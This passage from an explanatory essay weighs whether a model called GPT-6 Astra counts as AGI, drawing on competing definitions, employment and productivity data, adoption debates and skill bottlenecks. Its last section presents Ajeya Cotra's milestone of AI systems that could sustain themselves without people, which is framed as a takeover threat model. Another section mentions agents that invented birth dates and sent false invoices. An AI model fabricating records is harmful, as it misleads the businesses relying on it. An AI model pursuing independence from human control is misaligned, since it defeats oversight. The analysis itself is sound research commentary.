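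Three of the ten tasks require books, screenplays or discoveries good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Passing requires eight tasks, so a system must do at least one thing that almost no person achieves. The autumn's mathematical discoveries may satisfy the Nobel task, depending on how much human direction the judges allow. Not all of them would count for Astra, though, because a more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, as the AGI Society notes.

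The research firm Forrester reached the opposite verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester judged that Astra had just reached the first of four stages. But that stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and "under close supervision", so a model could meet Forrester's standard and still be unable to work alone for a week. This requirement is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition, which calls for autonomy across domains.

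Other judges applied stricter standards or looked for different abilities. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that he could do everything Astra did, only more slowly, and that it lacked a creative spark.

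| What AGI requires | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of requests | AGI, like much earlier models | Breadth matters, quality hardly does |
| Learning, collaboration and tool-building, at a first stage | AGI, but "barely competent" | A person may supervise closely |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | The games tested are small and have fixed goals |
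| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not shown | At least one success must be prize-level work |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Agents still fall short on many real jobs |
| Every human cognitive ability | Very unlikely | One childish failure is enough |
| A well-educated adult's abilities in ten domains | Unknown | Nobody has published a score for Astra |

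Verdicts on whether Astra is AGI differ mainly because people apply different standards. Agüera y Arcas and Walsh could agree about everything Astra can and cannot do and still reach different verdicts. Naming specific abilities makes the disagreement easier to investigate. For example, Astra has shown that it can learn a small game in few moves, but nobody has shown that it can spend a year learning a trade. An employer can use both statements without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

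### Growth and employment so far

Growth figures are hard to interpret because building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in the United States, including $7 billion on imported equipment, the project adds $3 billion to American GDP.

Building a data centre would add just as much to GDP if the centre turned out to be useless, since the construction workers would still have been paid. Productivity, or how much companies produce from the same labour and equipment, is a better sign of whether AI is doing valuable work.

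The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the strong signs is the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, but that share was rising long before current AI, so its continued rise is weak evidence of AI's effect. One of the mild signs is the growing share of computing equipment in companies' total equipment, which has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. Productivity growth showed no break from its recent trend. A large but less than explosive effect could fail to show up in any of the 12.

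The lab's employment data show a clearer pattern. They come from 25,000 American companies that used the payroll firm ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. The lab sorted occupations by how much of their work AI could affect, then compared employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Workers | Yearly change, most exposed jobs | Yearly change, least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
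| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

The rates for young workers imply that their employment fell by about 12% in the most exposed jobs over the whole period and rose by about 7% in the least exposed. Young workers made up only 7.4% of the sample. If 38% of them were in the most exposed jobs, as in the whole sample, a 12% loss would remove about one in 300 of all jobs. A change that seriously affects new graduates can therefore be nearly invisible in total employment.

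It is harder to show that AI caused the fall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites research that found junior employment fell at companies that adopted AI, relative to those that did not. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a company encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. The ADP sample ends five months before Astra's release. It also leaves out companies that opened or closed during the five years, so it misses any start-up that used AI instead of hiring people.

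The best argument against concentrating on the abilities AI systems lack is that a 23-year-old programmer who cannot find a first job needs help whatever the reason, and a government that pays unemployment benefits needs to know how many people are claiming them. Tests of a model's memory cannot replace a monthly count of jobs, and officials would be foolish to wait for researchers to agree about AGI before starting that count.

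The cause still matters for deciding what to do next. If remote work explains the missing jobs, better models won't necessarily make the problem worse, and changing how companies train junior staff might help. If AI explains them, the next model could affect older workers too. One clue is that, in the Stanford data, young people's employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear relationship with the use of AI as a collaborator. Tests of how long models can work alone might therefore help officials see which occupations to watch.

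### Slow adoption or missing abilities

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even powerful AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and institutions change slowly. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the larger gains came much later, when they redesigned their factories around electric power. In a follow-up that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean AI's effects would be small or predictable.

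Dwarkesh Patel thinks that people who blame slow adoption for AI's limited economic impact are overlooking what the models can't do. In December 2025, he argued that if models really were like skilled employees on a server, companwould adopt them faster than they hire people. Such a model could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers could also copy a good one, which would make it less risky than hiring a person, and companies hire people all the time. Office workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and because AI companies' revenue was a tiny fraction of that, Patel concluded that the models must lack something important.

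The comparison with hiring is persuasive, but employers get more from a person than ability. A human accountant can sign the accounts and lose her licence if she lies. Restrictions on a model's use can also delay its economic impact. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, large organisations had to switch the model on before their staff could use it, and the model refused to write working attacks on software even though it had the skill. Both restrictions may be sensible, but they reduce Astra's economic effect without making it less capable.

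Work with few outside barriers helps separate the two explanations. In the freelance test, no legal or organisational barrier kept the judges from accepting the agents' work, but they rejected most of it because it wasn't good enough. OpenAI's researchers also face few obstacles and are keen to use AI, yet by the company's own figures, agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Results like these support Patel's explanation for whole jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better explanation for drug development, where trials and approval would take years even if the thinking took no time.

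Distrust of agents can fit either explanation. A shop owner who won't let an agent pay suppliers may dislike new technology, or she may have heard that agents have invented birth dates and sent out false invoices. In the second case, her reluctance is a reasonable response to a fault in the agents. If developers fix such faults, adoption should speed up where fear of them was the obstacle. As models improve, slow institutions will account for more of the remaining delay, so Patel could have been right in 2025 and still be wrong about 2030.

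### Training one skill after another

People who focus on human-like learning could miss a transformation that happens without it. Developers can train models to do bookkeeping this year and handle insurance claims the next, then sell millions of copies. OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional environments" as part of Astra's development. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and Astra scored 41.4%. Such an improvement could affect jobs whether or not Astra learns like a person.

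How far this approach can go depends partly on how many workers need the same skill. If training a model in a new skill costs $5 million, that is $50 per worker for a skill that 100,000 people use, and $250,000 per worker for one that 20 people use. A developer would pay to train the model in the common skill. For the rare one, an employer would need a system that could learn on the job from a few examples, or would keep employing people. Efficient learning may therefore matter little for the first large wave of automation but a great deal for the work that remains.

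General improvements can also overtake specialised preparation. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent months writing instructions showing models how the company does particular jobs, but that several of these now made Astra perform worse, and that it found better methods without them. This suggests that a forecast based on adding up separately trained skills could be too slow. However, the example concerns written instructions, so it doesn't show that training in separate skills will become unnecessary.

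The technical framing can accommodate all this if people use it to identify which work AI systems can't do because they lack a particular ability. But it is a mistake to assume that a system must learn as people do before it can put anyone out of work.

### When a bottleneck falls and little changes

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to expose a gap between people and machines, and the best models closed it in about six months. In December, the newest version of Astra, which had a perfect score on the test, ran five small online businesses and made no sales. Its ability to learn games efficiently did not make it competent at running a business.

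Part of the reason is that a job may need several abilities at once. Suppose an AI agent starting a company must choose a product, remember what customers said and persuade strangers to buy. It succeeds at each of the first two tasks 95% of the time and at the third only 20% of the time. If the job requires all three and the outcomes are independent, the agent succeeds 18% of the time. Perfecting the first two abilities raises this only to 20%. Improving persuasion to 95% raises it to 86%, although persuasion is no harder to name as a bottleneck than the other two. Removing one bottleneck may therefore have almost no economic effect, while removing the next may have a sudden one.

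This explanation is convenient for anyone whose prediction has failed, because they can always blame another missing ability. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down beforehand what should happen once a particular ability arrives. ARC Prize did part of this when it warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, but it did not predict which jobs such a system could do. A more useful forecast might be that, within a year of agents learning to keep lessons from one project to the next, one of them will run a small shop at a profit in most of ten attempts. If agents gained that ability and the shops still lost money, the forecaster would have been wrong about what was holding agents back.

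Economic forecasts should also be testable. Someone who blames slow adoption for AI's limited economic impact should say when or in which industry the delay will end, since otherwise the explanation fits any result.

### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed a milestone that avoids arguments about definitions of intelligence and economic statistics. At the start of 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she tries to avoid the term "AGI". She suggested asking when there will be a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

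To keep running, the AIs would first have to use robots to repair the power stations and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, process it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new power plants. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks a population of AIs that can do this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects that many people who already call current models AGI would find this forecast crazy. She considers that an advantage of the milestone, because it reveals a disagreement that the term "AGI" hides.

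Ability alone would not be enough to reach it. AI systems might be able to run every power plant, but if people still did the work, the systems might not build enough robots in time. Cotra accepts this dependence on adoption because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly. She thinks regulation, culture and physical obstacles are unlikely to delay automation by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about electricity gives some reason to doubt this for power plants and mines, which are much harder to change than software companies.

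Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. The milestone is less suitable for questions about work, because AI agents could develop a drug or replace most office workers years before robots could maintain the electricity grid without human help. Forecasters also still have to ask which abilities AI lacks. Cotra points to two, learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, to explain why agents do worse on long, open-ended projects than on single tasks.

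Nobody can test the milestone directly, and Cotra expects a period in which it is unclear how replaceable the last human workers are. Smaller tests would be possible. For example, a data centre operator could keep its staff out of the building, with people ready to step in, and record how many days passed before something broke that the machines could not repair.
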